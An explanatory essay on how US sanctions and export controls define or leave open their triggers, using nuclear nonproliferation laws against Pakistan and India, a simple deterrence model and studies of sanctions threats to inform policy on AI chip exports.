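# Defined and Undefined Triggers for Sanctions and Export Controls, and Their Use for AI Chips

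## What a trigger is, and how trade restrictions are imposed

The trigger for a trade restriction is the event, fact or finding that brings it into force, tightens it or lifts it. A government can define the trigger in advance or leave it undefined. The U.S. Congress's *International Security Assistance Act of 1977* defined one in advance. Any country outside the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises would lose American economic aid, military aid and military credits if it "detonates a nuclear explosive device".

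The other measure is the is-informed letter, which tells a company that a particular export now needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, can send one without first changing its published rules or making the letter public. The letters can cover goods that previously needed no licence, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). Chip companies received such letters in 2022, before BIS issued its public rule on chip exports to China that October.

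A defined trigger is one that the government states in advance, precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether events have met it. The 1977 nuclear law has a defined trigger, because a foreign minister could read it and know which act would bring the penalty. An undefined trigger is one that officials leave to their own judgement, either by not stating it or by stating it in terms such as "contrary to national security". The letter has an undefined trigger, because the exporter has only broad wording about risk to go on until it arrives. Most measures fall somewhere between the two, because a restriction has several parts and a government can be exact about some and vague about others.

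### The four parts of a restriction

Those parts are the triggering condition, the body that makes the determination, the consequence, and the exit condition. The determination is the official finding that events have met the triggering condition, and the exit condition is what the target must do for the restriction to end.

The 1977 law states its condition and consequence about as exactly as legislation can. But it sets no exit condition, so a country that had tested a device could not learn from the text how to regain its aid. The law also included a waiver, a legal power to withhold or suspend a restriction even though its trigger has been met. The president could continue the aid by certifying in writing that ending it would seriously harm American nonproliferation aims or endanger the common defence. Congress rewrote the provision in 1994, extending the penalties to arms sales, bank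 loans and some ordinary exports, and forbidding the president to delegate the determination. The provision is now in the US Code (the collected federal statutes) as *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices*.

A control on states that support terrorism is nearly the reverse, with a loosely defined trigger and much clearer conditions for removal. The export-control section after *Authority of the President* in the Code requires a licence to send militarily useful goods to a country whose government has "repeatedly provided support for acts of international terrorism". The Secretary of State judges how much support counts as repeated. The president can lift the finding after certifying to Congress that the government has supported no terrorism for six months and has promised not to support any in future. The president can lift it sooner if the country's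 leadership and policies have fundamentally changed and its government has made the same promise.

The table lists these two alongside three measures that BIS runs: the Entity List, the chip version of the is-informed letter, and the Affiliates Rule. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which specified exports need a licence. The Affiliates Rule would extend a listed firm's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

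| Measure | Triggering condition | Who makes the determination | Consequence | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear detonation law (1994 text) | Defined: a state without recognised nuclear status sets off a device | The president in person | Defined: a fixed list of penalties | None stated |
| Terrorism-support control | Partly defined: "repeatedly" is a matter of judgement | The Secretary of State | Mostly defined: a licence requirement, with notice to Congress before any licence | Defined: six months without support plus assurances, or new leadership and policies plus assurances |
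| Entity List | Undefined, with published examples | A committee of departments | Undefined until the committee sets terms for each entry | Loosely stated: the conduct has stopped and is unlikely to return |
| Is-informed letter | Undefined: an "unacceptable risk" | A senior BIS official | A licence requirement for the exports that the letter names | None stated |
| Affiliates Rule (suspended) | Defined: listed firms own half or more of the company | The exporter, from ownership records | Defined: the owner's restrictions extend to the company | Partly defined: the company may ask for an exclusion from its owner's entry |

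No row of the table is exact in every column. The Affiliates Rule comes nearest, but it is not in force. BIS published it in September 2025 and suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects that date to a trade truce under which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earth minerals in return. A company can tell from its share register whether the rule would cover it, but not whether the rule will be in force in February 2027. How well defined a trigger is, then, is a matter of degree, and whether a measure with a precise condition applies at all can depend on a political bargain.

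### The American machinery

Sanctions and export controls are separate legal instruments, though they often serve the same purpose. A sanction is a restriction on trade, finance or travel that a government imposes on a country, firm or person because of its conduct. An export control bars certain goods, software or technology from going to certain places, users or uses without a licence. In the United States, three departments share responsibility for these restrictions, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles goods with both civilian and military uses, including advanced chips. The State Department licenses weapons, and an office in the Treasury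 runs financial sanctions.

Most of the power comes from two statutes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president regulate a wide range of transactions after declaring a national emergency. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) placed the statute at the centre of modern American sanctions. Its trigger is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and the president both describes the threat and finds that it exists. Congress limited the use of these powers to the threat in the declaration, so a new threat needs a new declaration. The Congressional Research Service also recorded doubts about whether the act's oversight provisions are strong enough for powers this broad.

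BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). ECRA wrote into ordinary statute a set of export controls that had previously rested on IEEPA, so BIS can act without a declared emergency. In a single sentence of the U.S. Code, Congress called for controls that are "transparent, predictable, and timely" and also flexible enough to meet new threats, two aims that are in tension. This tension predates ECRA. Congress declared a policy of minimising uncertainty in export controls in the Export Administration Act of 1979, and *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) describes the balance between security and export competitiveness as a problem that has occupied Congress and presidents for decades.

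BIS can attach a control to a good, a recipient, a use or an activity. For a good, the exporter compares its product with a published list, where the entries for AI chips include numerical thresholds. A control on a use depends largely on what the exporter knows. Under BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, a company needs a licence for many less powerful chips and computers if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a supercomputer in China. In both cases the exporter makes the initial decision about whether a control applies and is responsible if that decision is wrong. Controls on activities apply to people as well as products. Since October 2022, American citizens and firms have needed licences to support advanced chip production in China, even when the items involved are not controlled. In November 2026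 BIS issued a further rule on remote access, which covers buyers who use advanced chips in a third country's data centre without importing them.

The effect of a licence requirement depends on the licence review policy, which states how officials will approach applications. A presumption of denial makes the requirement almost a ban, a presumption of approval makes it closer to paperwork, and case-by-case review leaves the result open. The supercomputer and chip rule uses all three: a presumption of denial for most applications involving firms headquartered in China, a presumption of approval for most firms from the United States and close allies, and case-by-case review for much of the rest. BIS can therefore change a control's effect a great deal without changing the condition that triggers it. In January 2026, for example, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*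 moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, subject to stated conditions. An exporter of such chips can tell that it needs a licence, but officials decide later whether to grant one.

The Entity List restricts exports to particular recipients. The listing standard in BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities* requires fairly strong evidence but defines very broadly what that evidence must show. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has engaged in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS gives five examples and says the list is not exhaustive. One example, obstructing an inspection of where goods ended up, is concrete enough for a firm to avoid, although a firm can also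 be listed because its own government will not allow the inspection. Another covers conduct that poses a risk of breaking the export rules and raises "sufficient concern" among officials.

Representatives of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury vote on each case. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a majority to add a name and a unanimous vote to remove one, so the voting rules alone make removal harder than listing. A department that disagrees with a decision can appeal it as far as the president. A listed organisation may apply for removal, and BIS answers in writing.

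The same committee can choose an is-informed letter over a published listing. ECRA authorises BIS to notify an individual company instead of amending the rules. BIS may give the notice orally if a signed letter follows within two working days. BIS can also publish rule changes quickly, because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to invite public comment first. It relied on that exemption when it extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

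### Denial and coercion

Governments use trade restrictions for two purposes that call for different triggers. Denial keeps a capability from a rival regardless of the rival's behavior. Coercion tries to change that behavior, either by deterring an act or by getting the rival to reverse one.

Two Chinese companies, both discussed in Steinfeld's *Chips, China and Choke Points*, illustrate the difference. The Obama administration put the telecommunications firm ZTE on the Entity List in 2016 for re-exporting goods to Iran in breach of American sanctions. ZTE reached a settlement with the Justice Department and came off the list in 2017. In December 2020 the Trump administration listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, out of concern that civilian chip technology would flow to the Chinese military. It set a presumption of denial for equipment needed only for the most advanced chip production.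 ZTE could settle because it was listed for a specific act, but a settlement could not have resolved the concern about SMIC, which was about what the company might become able to make.

For denial, the natural trigger is a fact about the good or the buyer's capabilities. An exit condition matters little, because the buyer's good behaviour does not change what a chip can do. Precision still matters, mostly to exporters, who must work out which products are restricted. Coercion needs a trigger based on the target's conduct, and the exit condition matters as much as the trigger. It also needs assurance, meaning the target's grounds for believing that it will be spared if it complies. A government that expects the restriction to stay in place regardless has no reason to give anything up.

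American officials have mostly described the chip controls as denial. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* traces them to a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, then national security advisor, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. The following year Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said of China, "No way are we going to let them catch up." But ECRA permits controls that serve foreign policy aims such as human rights as well as those that preserve American military superiority, and a control's purpose can change. The Affiliates Rule is a form of denial, since it would stop listed firms from buying through subsidiaries. Washington then suspended the rule in exchange for Chinese minerals, so it has become, at least in part, a bargaining instrument.

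### Rules and standards

Lawyers call exact legal wording a rule and open wording a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, sets out in advance what is forbidden, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves an official or a court to decide afterwards. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, analysed the choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) as a question of when to do the work of deciding what the law requires. Rules take more work to write, because lawmakers must do the research before any case arises. Standards take more work to apply, because the people subject to them and the people enforcing them must work out what they mean each time. Rules therefore tend to save work overall when the same situation comes up often.

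Chip exports seem to fit that description well, because there are a great many similar shipments and chips have a few measurable properties. But chips improve and designers adapt to whatever limit the government sets, so BIS has to keep rewriting the rule. Nuclear tests are so rare that their frequency alone would hardly justify a rule, but a detonation is so easy to describe that writing the rule took Congress very little effort.

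Kaplow's analysis omits much of what is distinctive about trade restrictions, whose target is often a rival government that will read the wording for its own purposes. Three arguments about defined triggers depend on this wider setting. The first concerns deterrence: a government that knows which act will bring which penalty has reason to hold back, though the counterargument is that it also learns how far it can safely go. The second is that companies and allied governments can invest and plan around a restriction only if they know beforehand when it will apply. The third is that officials who need not state a trigger can enforce restrictions arbitrarily, favouring one firm, punishing another or trading a restriction away, while outsiders have no stated condition to hold them to.

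## How a defined trigger deters

The deterrence argument assumes that the target knows where the line is, expects punishment if it crosses, and expects to be left alone if it does not. It also assumes that the target would lose more from the punishment than it would gain by crossing.

A short calculation puts the premises together. Let B be what the target gains by crossing and C what the restriction would cost it. Let p be the chance that the restriction follows if the target crosses, and q the chance that the restriction comes even if it does not. Crossing is then worth B − pC on average, and holding back is worth −qC. The target does better by holding back when −qC is larger than B − pC, which rearranges to:

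(p − q)C > B

Suppose the target would gain 30 by crossing and lose 100 if restricted. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the left side is 80, which is more than 30, so the threat deters. If q rises to 0.7 and p stays at 0.9, the left side falls to 20 and the threat fails, even though punishment for crossing is still 90% likely. The target now expects to lose 70 if it doesn't cross and only 60 if it does (an expected penalty of 90, less the gain of 30), so it does better by crossing.

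With these numbers, the threat stops working once q passes 0.6. A heavier penalty can make up for some of that. If C is 200 and q is 0.7, the left side is 40 and the threat works again. But if p and q are equal, no penalty is heavy enough, because the target is equally likely to suffer it either way. All four quantities are the target's estimates, so a threat that Washington intends to carry out can still fail if the target thinks it is a bluff.

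### How definition changes p and q

A government that has threatened a penalty often has reasons not to impose it once the target has acted, because its own exporters would lose sales or it needs the target's help with something else. The target knows this and discounts the threat. A law that names the act and requires a penalty makes inaction harder, because the president must either impose the penalty or publicly waive it. That raises p. The law must be both precise and mandatory to have this effect. If a precise law only permits a penalty, officials can decline to impose it, and if a law requires a penalty but has a vague trigger, they can decline to find that events have met it.

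A defined trigger lowers q by making clear which conduct will not set it off. The 1977 nuclear law does not cut aid to any country that has not detonated a nuclear device. Wording such as "contrary to national security" cannot give countries that assurance.

A precise statute gives the target only limited reassurance, because it constrains officials only when they act under that statute. The president has other powers with looser triggers, including the emergency powers in IEEPA. The target cares about its chance of facing a comparable restriction for any reason, and one clear law among several vague ones may hardly reduce that chance.

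Publishing the line is also almost enough by itself to make the first premise true, although some strategists think a rival who is unsure where the line is will stay further away from it.

### Nuclear programmes and American aid

The best evidence comes from American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Until the 1970s, the United States had not consistently punished countries that sought them. Congress then passed a series of laws that required penalties, including the 1977 detonation law. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller tested the effect of this change using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset he compiled of American nonproliferation sanctions, and detailed studies of the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes.

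He found that since the late 1970s the threat of sanctions had deterred countries from starting nuclear programmes, but that sanctions had been ineffective at stopping programmes already under way. The deterrent effect depended on how much a country relied on the United States for its economy and security. That dependence makes up most of C in the inequality, because Congress can take little away from a government that trades little with America and receives no American aid or protection.

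A selection effect reconciles the two findings. Leaders weigh the likely penalties before starting a nuclear programme. Those with a lot to lose are deterred, so there is no sanctions episode to count. The governments that go ahead are mostly those that depend little on the United States or want the bomb badly enough to accept the penalties, and sanctions then fail against them. Miller developed this argument in *Stopping the Bomb* (2018). In a review roundtable on the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Matthew Fuhrmann highlighted its finding that sanctions against programmes that had already begun succeeded in 3 of 22 cases, or about 14%. He compared this to traffic law, where the number of speeding tickets is a poor measure of how many drivers slowed down.

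A failing policy can also be defended by claiming that its successes are invisible, so the argument needs a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Miller predicts that if the threat of sanctions deterred countries, new nuclear weapons programmes should have declined after the laws were passed, mainly among countries that depend on the United States. The record roughly fits this prediction. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976. By Miller's account, no country firmly aligned with the United States has started one since the late 1970s, while several others have.

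The selection argument also explains why sanctions sometimes work after a government has started a nuclear programme: they can change its mind if they prove more likely or more costly than it expected. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before Congress had made the threat credible, so they had underestimated p, and both gave way once Washington applied pressure. Iran backed down, at least for a time, after a broad group of countries imposed sanctions together, and Miller attributes this to costs higher than its leaders had expected. Even a well-defined trigger can fail to deter when B is large. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear devices in 1998 while the detonation law was in force.

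This is weaker evidence for defined triggers in particular than for credible threats in general. The laws of the 1970s were more precise than what came before, but they were also mandatory, and Washington began to impose sanctions regularly in the same years. Miller treats a threat as credible if Congress has committed the country to it or if Washington has imposed the sanctions, so his results cannot separate the effect of exact wording from that of obligation or practice. The detonation law also applies only at the end of a weapons programme, whereas Miller finds a change in decisions to begin one. A precise trigger can plausibly deter the early steps towards it, but a government could also have read the laws as a sign of general American resolve and paid little attention to the exact terms.

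### Other reasons for the decline

The roundtable's reviewers mostly accepted that the threat of sanctions mattered. Their objections concern how much else was going on.

Julia Macdonald pointed out that the main nuclear exporters formed a suppliers' group in the mid-1970s to restrict the sale of sensitive technology, just as Congress was passing its laws. Some countries may have held back because they could no longer buy what they needed. Miller answered that supplier controls would not explain why the decline was concentrated among American allies, since the Soviet Union also belonged to the group. He seems right about the pattern, but scarcer supplies and the threat of sanctions could still have reinforced each other among allies, who faced both.

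Fuhrmann raised the same difficulty about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Miller's statistical analysis had found that treaty membership and dependence on the United States were each associated with a lower chance of pursuing weapons. But the treaty might also have changed countries' behaviour whether or not they had joined, and a test for that effect would overlap almost completely with a test for the effect of the laws passed a few years later. Miller replied by pointing to the four programmes that began between 1970 and 1976, which suggest that the treaty alone was not enough.

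Statistics also can't fully settle this question. Few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, so recoding a handful of cases can change the results, as CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* warns. The larger problem it raises is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. The same is true of the American laws.

Andrew Coe objected that Miller undervalued inducements. Like a penalty for crossing, a reward for holding back should work when it is large enough and the target believes in it. With a reward R added to the inequality, the target holds back when (p − q)C + (s − t)R > B, where s is the chance of receiving the reward after holding back and t is the chance of receiving it after crossing. Coe argued that inducements failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive them whatever they did, in which case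 s equals t and the reward has no effect. Miller replied that he had made no sweeping claim against inducements, and agreed that they had mattered with Iran and might have worked with Pakistan if the offer had been better.

Jayita Sarkar was the most sceptical. She concluded that policy looked more like case-by-case judgement than a rule, because American presidents made repeated exceptions. Jimmy Carter used waivers to keep nuclear fuel going to India after Congress tightened the law in 1978, and Washington largely ignored Pakistan's programme while it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Miller conceded the exceptions but argued that the change from earlier decades was still large, because before 1964 Washington rarely threatened proliferators and even considered helping France. Both can be right, since p can be far higher than it was before the laws even though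 each exception lowers it for the next country that thinks it might be equally useful to Washington.

### Threats that ended without sanctions

If selection effects are real, other disputes should also include threats that succeeded and so never led to sanctions. Such threats are hard to find because governments usually make security threats in private, and a target that gives in has good reason to keep quiet about it. Of the 116 sanctions cases in the standard dataset of the 1990s, only five ended at the threat stage.

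Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, avoided this problem by studying American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules. In these fields the law sets out a formal procedure for threatening sanctions, so the threats are documented. The United States never imposed the sanctions in 69% of the 195 cases, and in two-thirds of those the other government made significant concessions. When the United States did impose sanctions, the success rate was 42%. The gap was widest in labour disputes, where 15 of 26 threats succeeded and none of the seven imposed sanctions did.

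Threats look less effective in a larger dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), which covers many sending countries and all kinds of dispute (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005*, 2014). *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) used 625 threats from TIES and found that 21% of threats succeeded, compared with 33% of imposed sanctions. This looks like the reverse of Drezner's result.

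Much of the conflict comes from different denominators. Drezner's success rate for threats excludes threats that were followed by sanctions, while Morgan and Kobayashi's includes them. The table counts both sets of cases the same way.

| | Drezner: US economic and regulatory disputes | TIES cases used by Morgan and Kobayashi |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 195 | 625 |
| Target gave in before any sanctions | 90 (46% of threats) | 134 (21% of threats) |
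| Neither sanctions nor success | 45 | 206 |
| Sanctions imposed | 60 | 285 |
| Target gave in after sanctions | 25 (42% of those imposed) | 93 (33% of those imposed) |
| Success rate among threats that ended without sanctions | 67% | 39% |

By Drezner's method, threats succeed more often than imposed sanctions in both datasets, by 25 percentage points in his data and about 7 in TIES. The method favours threats somewhat, because it leaves out failed threats when sanctions follow. A more reliable finding is that most concessions came before any sanctions were imposed (90 of 115 in Drezner's cases and 134 of 227 in TIES), so a study of imposed sanctions alone would miss most of the successes.

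TIES also allows nearly a direct test of definition, because its coders recorded whether each threat clearly stated what the target had to change to avoid sanctions. Clear threats succeeded more often, even after Morgan and Kobayashi controlled for trade ties, alliances and type of government. Clarity may not have caused that success, since governments may find it easiest to be clear when they want something small and simple that the target would readily give up anyway. The target can also learn from a clear demand what would satisfy the sender, but not whether the sender is bound to act if the target refuses.

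Other results from the same study fit poorly with the idea that governments calculate as the inequality assumes. In a standard bargaining model, a target is more likely to give in when the issue matters a great deal to the sender, because the sender is then more likely to follow through. Morgan and Kobayashi found instead that threats over security issues, such as territory and arms supplies, succeeded less often. But they classed all these issues as important to the target too, so B was probably high in the same cases, and the inequality would predict more failures. Their measure cannot separate the effect of an issue's importance to the sender from the effect of its importance to the target.

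Morgan and Kobayashi prefer a different explanation, based on C. Firms bear the sanctions that governments impose, and they adapt. Companies that lose $3 million of trade a year to a sanction find other customers and suppliers, change their business or close, and after that there is little further damage. Firms would have to adjust again to restore the old trade after the sanction was lifted. If this is right, C is smaller than the value of the lost trade, and the target can avoid it only by giving in early. A restriction would then deter best before it is imposed and lose most of its power to extract concessions soon after it begins. This would also help to explain Miller's finding that sanctions prevented nuclear programmes but rarely ended them.

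Nearly all of the threats in both datasets demanded that a government change something it was already doing. The strategist Thomas Schelling called this compellence, to distinguish it from deterrence. Both datasets leave out any government that read the law and avoided doing anything that would provoke a threat.

### Punishment whatever the target does

The remaining premise is the one about being left alone. Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) calls it crucial but often overlooked. The commentary, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, borrows a point from Richard Nephew, who worked on sanctions in the American team that negotiated with Iran. If targets come to think that almost nothing they do will satisfy the other side, they have little reason to change, however much the sanctions hurt. In the earlier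 example, this is the case where q is 0.7.

Miller argues that Washington made its threats credible but then gave states reason to doubt that complying would spare them. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, yet the sanctions stayed and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal assurances, and eight years later Washington backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its leader. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, despite evidence that Iran was complying. North Korea is a more mixed case, because Washington repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised under a 1994 agreement, but North Korea had also started a secret enrichment programme.

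These histories do not all involve the same penalty, and the Libyan campaign was not a punishment for nuclear activity. Such differences, including the legal grounds, may matter little to a government that expects ruin whether or not it holds back. The same would be true of Beijing if Chinese leaders expect chip controls to continue whatever they do.

High q can also be mistaken for low p. Macdonald suggested in Saunders and colleagues' roundtable that Taiwan may have believed American threats in the 1970s but carried on anyway, because it feared that the United States would abandon it even if it complied. A government that thinks a threat is a bluff and one that expects to suffer even if it complies will both ignore the threat, so they look the same from outside. They need opposite remedies, because toughening the threat may work on the first but will probably make things worse with the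 second.

Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, describes an assurance dilemma in which the steps a government takes to make its threats more credible tend to make its promises of restraint less credible. Suppose that a government imposes some early penalties, builds the capacity to impose more and says it is determined to resist the target everywhere. If that raises p from 0.6 to 0.9 but also raises q from 0.1 to 0.65, the gap between them halves and the left side of the inequality drops from 50 to 25. With B at 30, a threat that used to work no longer does. Pauly's later book, *The Art of Coercion* (2025), applies the argument to South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and says it helps explain why strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time.

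A defined trigger is one of the few devices that could raise p without raising q, because it commits the government to punishing one act and marks others as safe. Its success depends partly on whom the government is trying to influence. A country that has never crossed the line needs only to believe that restraint will keep it safe, but a country already under sanctions needs to believe that they will end. A precise trigger helps with that only if the condition for lifting them is also credible.

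Laws that bind the president to punish can weaken a target's belief that changing its behaviour will bring relief. *Strengthening the Economic Arsenal* (Rosenberg and Tama, 2019) notes that the Obama administration could not offer Iran or Cuba complete relief because Congress would not repeal the main sanctions laws, and that this limited what either country was willing to concede. In 2017 Congress gave itself further powers to limit sanctions relief. The Treasury removed 450 people and organisations from its sanctions lists in 2014 and 388 in 2017, but only 52 in 2018. Rosenberg and Tama treat the drop as a sign that targets had less reason to expect release, though the totals do not show how many of those still listed had done anything to earn removal.

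They also give an example of a clear exit that went unused. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States and Europe said they would lift sanctions if Russia carried out the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. Russia did not, evidently because its leaders valued what they would have had to give up more than sanctions relief. Rosenberg and Tama thought the prospect of heavier sanctions might still have helped to deter Russia from advancing further, but its full-scale invasion in 2022 showed that any such effect was temporary.

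As one remedy, Miller suggests in the CNAS commentary that Washington should sometimes lift sanctions imposed for other reasons along with the nuclear ones. A government that gives up a weapons programme but remains under much the same restrictions because of separate triggers for terrorism or human rights has gained very little by respecting the nuclear trigger, even though it was told exactly what that trigger was.

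## Who decides that the trigger has been met

A precise trigger with a mandatory penalty should raise p, the chance that crossing the line brings the restriction. But a government usually keeps three ways to avoid or end the penalty. Officials can decline to determine that the trigger has been met, they can make that determination and then waive the penalty, or the legislature can change the law once the penalty starts to hurt people at home. The first two lower p again. Changing the law mostly lowers C, the cost, because a penalty that lasts six months does far less damage than one that lasts ten years.

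All three happened in American dealings with Pakistan and India between 1979 and 1999.

### Pakistan and the yearly certificate

*Confrontation and Retreat*, Robert Hathaway's history for the Arms Control Association, describes three laws, each known by its sponsor's name, that covered different stages of a nuclear weapons programme. The Symington amendment of 1976 cut off most aid to any country caught trafficking in enrichment technology (which can turn uranium into bomb material) outside international safeguards. The Glenn amendment of 1977 covered the detonation of a nuclear device. The Pressler amendment of 1985 applied only to Pakistan and covered the stage between those two. It ended most economic and military aid unless the president certified every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting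 one.

On paper, Pressler was the hardest of the three to evade, because aid stopped if the president did nothing. The other two imposed a penalty only after a president made a finding.

In 1979 President Carter found that Pakistan had met the Symington trigger, and suspended aid. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Pakistan became the channel for American help to the Afghan resistance, and the Reagan administration persuaded Congress to grant a five-year waiver. Presidents also signed the Pressler certificate every year from 1985 to 1989. The part of the certificate about how aid would affect the risk was a matter of judgement, since nobody could prove it. The factual part, about possession, also left room for interpretation, because a country might hold all the parts of a bomb without having assembled them. Congress settled that point for the detonation law in 1994 by defining a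 device as one "assembled or disassembled". The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported a declassified memo showing that the State Department knew of an active Pakistani weapons project by 1983. The memo does not by itself show that the later certificates were false, because a country can have a weapons project without possessing a weapon.

The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) shows the pressure on officials most clearly. Pervez, a Pakistani national arrested in July 1987, had tried to buy beryllium and a special steel for uranium centrifuges. His arrest raised the question of whether to apply a fourth law, the Solarz amendment, which ended aid to any government that illegally sought American material for a nuclear weapon, directly or through agents. Lawyers at the State and Justice departments wanted to give the president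 as much discretion as possible, possibly including the freedom to wait for the trial. Representative Stephen Solarz said Congress meant the president to act on the balance of the evidence. Kenneth Adelman, head of the government's arms control agency, feared that the State Department would "lawyer their way around" the amendment. American officials also had information that Pakistan had enriched uranium above 90%, although its ruler, General Zia, had accepted a limit of 5%.

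On December 17, 1987, a jury convicted Pervez, and Reagan told Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. In January 1988 Reagan found that Pakistan had met the Solarz trigger and waived the penalty at once.

The Solarz amendment had a waiver, so Reagan could accept the facts and continue the aid. Under the Pressler amendment, which had no waiver, an adverse finding would have cut off aid to a partner in the Afghan war. Two decisions can't prove that a waiver leads to more candid findings, and the illegal purchasing would have been hard to deny after the verdict anyway. But Representative James Leach had predicted something similar at a hearing that July, when he warned that the Solarz amendment put so much pressure on the administration that a waiver was "virtually inevitable".

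In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush did not sign the Pressler certificate, and aid to Pakistan stopped. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan the year before. It is hard to say how much his decision was due to Pakistan's nuclear programme and how much to Washington's reduced need for Pakistan.

### The tests of May 1998

The Glenn amendment left much less room for interpretation. India announced nuclear tests on May 11 and 13, 1998, and President Clinton signed the determination on May 13. Pakistan announced tests on May 28 and 30, and Clinton signed a second determination on May 30. These determinations were the law's first use in 21 years (Grimmett 2001, *Nuclear Sanctions*).

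Clinton could not waive the penalties on his own. The original law had allowed a presidential waiver, but Congress left this out when it revised the law in 1981. A former aide to Senator Glenn explained that the revision's supporters expected Reagan to waive the penalties for a Pakistani test because of the Afghan war (quoted in Morrow and Carriere, 1999, *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*). Clinton chose not to delay the sanctions for 30 days of congressional session, which would also have given Congress a fast procedure for authorising waivers.

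Because the finding was beyond dispute, officials could use their discretion only over the consequences. They took until June 18 to announce the details. The law required the United States to oppose international loans to both countries, and the administration decided that abstaining on an International Monetary Fund (IMF) loan to Pakistan would be enough. The law also barred American banks from lending to the two governments, until the Treasury interpreted it to exempt the banks.

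Congress went further and exempted farm credit from the sanctions for a year. The Glenn amendment exempted food from its ban on aid but not from its ban on government credit. Pakistan, the largest foreign buyer of American white wheat, paid almost entirely with credit guaranteed by the US government, and it was about to hold a wheat auction. The Senate approved the exemption 98–0 on July 9, less than two months after the first Indian test. Clinton signed the bill on July 14, the day before the auction closed, and American farmers won the contract.

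John Glenn had threatened to hold up the wheat bill unless its sponsors dropped a provision giving the president wider power to waive sanctions. They dropped it, but the Senate passed it separately within a week, while Glenn was away. The provision, known as the first Brownback amendment, became law in October 1998. It let the president waive for one year most of the economic penalties under the Glenn, Symington and Pressler amendments, and Clinton used it that autumn. The second Brownback amendment, in October 1999, removed the time limit and extended the waiver power to military and export-control penalties.

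Hathaway observes that seventeen months after its nuclear tests, Pakistan was better off under American nuclear law than at any time since 1990. The tests had met the most clearly defined trigger in those laws, and Congress had responded by allowing relief from penalties that predated the tests.

The second amendment permitted relief but did not require it. In October 1999 Clinton used it broadly for India, but for Pakistan only to allow bank loans and farm credit. Pakistan's army had seized power that month, which triggered a separate ban on aid after coups. President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries on September 22, 2001, eleven days after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington. Congress also added a new defined trigger, under which the waivers for either country would lapse if that country conducted another nuclear test.

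### What the sanctions cost

Morrow and Carriere found that the sanctions had a modest effect on India and a severe one on Pakistan, so a lack of harm does not explain why Washington relented.

India lost little aid, because the law exempted two-thirds of the roughly $54 million in American development assistance it was due that year. The loss of private money mattered more. Net capital inflows in April to June 1998 were $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, a difference of about 1% of India's GDP, and India made up the loss by selling over $4 billion in bonds to Indians abroad. Morrow and Carriere blame most of the fall in the stock market on the government's economic policy and a smaller part on sanctions.

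Pakistan depended on the IMF, so it was hurt when the United States and its partners blocked the remaining $1.2 billion of an IMF credit and other lenders lost confidence. Foreign reserves fell from $1.4 billion in April to $458 million in early November, the rupee lost 28% of its open-market value by mid-July, and growth for the year was 3.1%, against a forecast of 6%. Pakistan caused some of this damage itself by freezing all foreign-currency accounts on the day of its first tests, which stopped the money that Pakistanis abroad had been sending home. The US International Trade Commission judged that the sanctions had a larger effect in Pakistan than in India, but warned that the effect was difficult to separate from other events.

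Investors were already pricing in a retreat from the sanctions. Indian shares fell almost 10% relative to other Asian markets after Washington published the details of the sanctions, and rose about 12% after the 98–0 vote. If a government deciding whether to test also expects Congress to turn against the sanctions within months, C is much smaller than the list of penalties implies, even when p is close to 1.

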